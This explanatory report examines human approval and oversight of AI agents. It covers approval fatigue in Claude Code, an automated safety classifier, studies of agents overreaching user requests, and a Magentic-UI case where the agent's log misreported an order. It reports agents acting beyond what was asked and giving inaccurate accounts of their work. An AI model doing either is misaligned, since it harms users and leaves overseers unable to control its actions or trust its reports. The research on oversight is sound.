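Approval can do harm even when the process works as intended, because a person may overrule an AI that was right. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to weigh the gains against the losses. Every experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

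The results use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Together, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
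| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but on average people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The estimated gain for creating content is based on only 34 results and could be zero.

The last two rows matter most for approval. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with experiments that changed only the task and kept the screen layout, AI accuracy and pool of participants the same. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people can tell when to trust the AI only if they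 are good at the task themselves.

The bird task meets the Stanford scale's definition of H3, a partnership that does better than either partner alone. The hotel review task does not, although someone checking the AI's verdict on a review might feel just as much like a partner. The experiments suggest that, for decision tasks, many of the H3 partnerships workers chose in the Stanford survey would not meet this definition. However, results varied enormously between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any one task.

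The benefit of pairing people with AI can also disappear as the AI improves. If the AI in the bird experiment reached 95% accuracy while the people stayed at 81%, the two together might do worse than the AI alone, as happened with the hotel reviews. The meta-analysis only covers studies up to mid-2023, and AI has improved a great deal since.

Where the law requires a human decision, the AI working alone isn't an option, so the relevant comparison is with people alone (+0.64) rather than with the better of the two.

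### Testers, approvals and dangerous commands

Anthropic ran a much larger test of approval in 2026 with its coding agent, Claude Code, which used to ask for approval by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. As an alternative, the company built auto mode, in which a second AI system checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's environment.

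Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused it about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session, but about 5% of the time when they had already answered 50 or more requests. Each session had only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. The difference could reflect fatigue, but it could also arise because testers who click through quickly reach their fiftieth request sooner.

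The same figures give a rough estimate of how well people and auto mode would do together. If either could block a command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%. That is more than either stopped alone, so it technically meets the definition of H3, but people refused only six commands that auto mode let through, which adds about half a percentage point. People might do better if auto mode had already removed the routine requests and left them a few doubtful ones, but the experiment didn't test this.

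Anthropic has an interest in this result, because customers get more from an agent that doesn't stop to ask. The company also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because a filter that blocked every command would have scored 100%. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so developers protecting their own work might be more careful, but they would have to be much more careful to get from 13.6% to a rate a safety manager would accept.

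People did much better in a smaller experiment about everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) gave 113 people without a software background a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and the third group set rules in advance to allow, ask about or forbid four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

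| | Approve each action | Automated review | Rules set in advance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overreaching actions blocked (approximate) | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Average number of approval requests | 18.0 | Not given | 10.9 |

The table's percentages are calculated from Yan's counts for the third group and the reported gaps between groups. The people who approved each action blocked slightly more than the automated reviewer did, though the six-point gap could easily be chance. Anthropic found the reverse. Yan's participants had 18 requests to read instead of dozens, and the requests were about familiar things like purchases and emails. Even so, they let through about two in five of the actions nobody asked for.

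Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. An agent that books a flight and then offers to reserve a seat has gone beyond its instructions, but the traveller might be pleased. Yan counts every unrequested action as overreach, so the experiment measures how well people hold an agent to their original request, a stricter standard than preventing harm.

### Checking finished work

Some reviewers have to judge whether an agent's result is right by looking at the result and a record of how the agent reached it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser for a user. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions.

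Twelve employees of a large technology company used the agent for three set tasks. Of the 31 attempts that did not hit time limits or technical faults, the person and the agent together got 16 wrong. They did worst at working out how much a family of four would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, failing in ten of twelve attempts. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a restaurant order, and the user read the log and believed it, but the basket held only two.

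Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed a clearer display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a test with another twelve people, users found errors faster but weren't meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than users of the old display were. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had followed a reasonable process.

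With only twelve participants, the study can't rule out a modest gain in accuracy. But supervisors who feel sure have little reason to look again, so the rise in misplaced confidence is still worrying for a company that plans to fix its approval step with a better screen.

### What users of coding agents do

In everyday use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Most requests are probably harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would approve most of them, and the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point skipped the permission checks or told the tool not to ask again about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

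Experienced users approve fewer actions one by one, but they partly make up for this by interrupting more. Anthropic found in February 2026 that users with about ten sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns (its stretches of work between messages), compared with about 9% for more experienced users. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that experienced users are still watching. However, the figures compare newer accounts with older ones, and people who dislike the tool probably leave before they become experienced, so some of the difference may be due to who stays.

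Users also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching errors. The most common reason, in 32% of cases, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone. Few of the listed reasons seem to involve stopping a harmful action in time.

Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But among agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models, the share of actions showing some human involvement falls from 87% in the simplest tasks to 67% in complex ones. Claude made these classifications from limited information and could not see any later review.

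People do keep control of the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each user message set off about ten actions, and a typical session had about four exchanges. Approving every action would therefore mean around 40 approvals per session.

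Users who knew the subject did better. After adjusting for the kind of work and its value, sessions reached a verified success 15% of the time when the user seemed to be a novice at the task, and 28% to 33% of the time when the user was rated intermediate or higher. In sessions that ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code written 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. This fits the result for the bird pictures, where people who were good at the task added the most. It also suggests that a company should choose approvers for their knowledge of the work rather than their seniority or free time.

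Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode. Unless they change the setting, users now have a veto and an automated check instead of the approval right they previously had by default.

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of each action as "already showing strain". The alternatives it lists include reviewing an agent's plan before it starts, letting people modify a proposed action, and having agents flag irreversible steps and their own uncertainty.

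Some evidence supports having people review plans. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see and only 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic doesn't report how many dangerous plans they catch. With plan review, the refund agent's supervisor might approve the rules for cracked goods once a week instead of approving 300 separate payments.

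Reducing the number of approval requests is not enough by itself to prevent overreach. In Yan's study, the group that set rules in advance received about 40% fewer requests but blocked the least overreach. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions, and then approved most of what came up. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through. Setting up the rules also took time, so the group didn't reliably save any overall. A firm "never" would have protected them better, but people seem reluctant to commit to one before seeing the case.

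Checking a sample of an AI's decisions is more realistic than checking all of them. In the workshops in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by regrading all the tests themselves, then realised they couldn't finish. They found it more manageable to check a subset, such as tests with full marks, no marks, unusual answers or a narrow fail. The workshops did not measure whether this catches more errors. Checking a subset also depends on guessing correctly where the AI is weak.

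Requiring approval only for irreversible actions keeps the number of requests small, since Anthropic classed only 0.8% of agents' actions as irreversible. Magentic-UI already limits approval in this way, and its users still accepted a wrong figure for the aquarium passes. A reversible mistake is harmless only if somebody notices it in time to undo it, so a company that drops approval for reversible actions needs another way of finding errors, such as a weekly audit.

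### Time, information and a second reviewer

There is a stronger case for giving approvers more time than for giving them more information. Pilots missed more conflicts under time pressure. But Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor a display of the AI's confidence significantly changed how well people and AI performed together, and the clearer display for Magentic-UI mainly made people faster.

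The order in which reviewers see information may matter more than how much they see. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research from 2020 in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing a wrong answer from an AI. It recommends that reviewers record their own judgment before the AI's answer appears. But the reviewer then does the whole job, so a shop with 300 refunds a day might do this for only ten.

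The book also recommends asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with the AI. That would have helped the recruiting director in the interviews by Lee and colleagues, who felt that only disagreeing with the AI required a justification. The book gives no measurements of how well either method works, and a hurried reviewer could paste the same reason every time.

Automated first review has the strongest reported results, though most come from Anthropic, which sells it. Besides running the experiment, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using an AI model to grade the harm. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the gap may exist because people doing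 riskier work preferred manual approval.

Automated review still leaves some decisions to people. If auto mode blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice depends on people being more careful with a few serious requests than with hundreds of trivial ones, which is a reasonable assumption, but none of these experiments tested it directly.

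A shop could use Anthropic's method to test its own staff. It could add 20 fake claims to a month's refund requests, with payment disabled, and count how many the supervisor refuses. If she catches 18, her approval is worth waiting for. If she catches three, the shop should change the number of requests, the time she has or how the requests are presented, then repeat the test.
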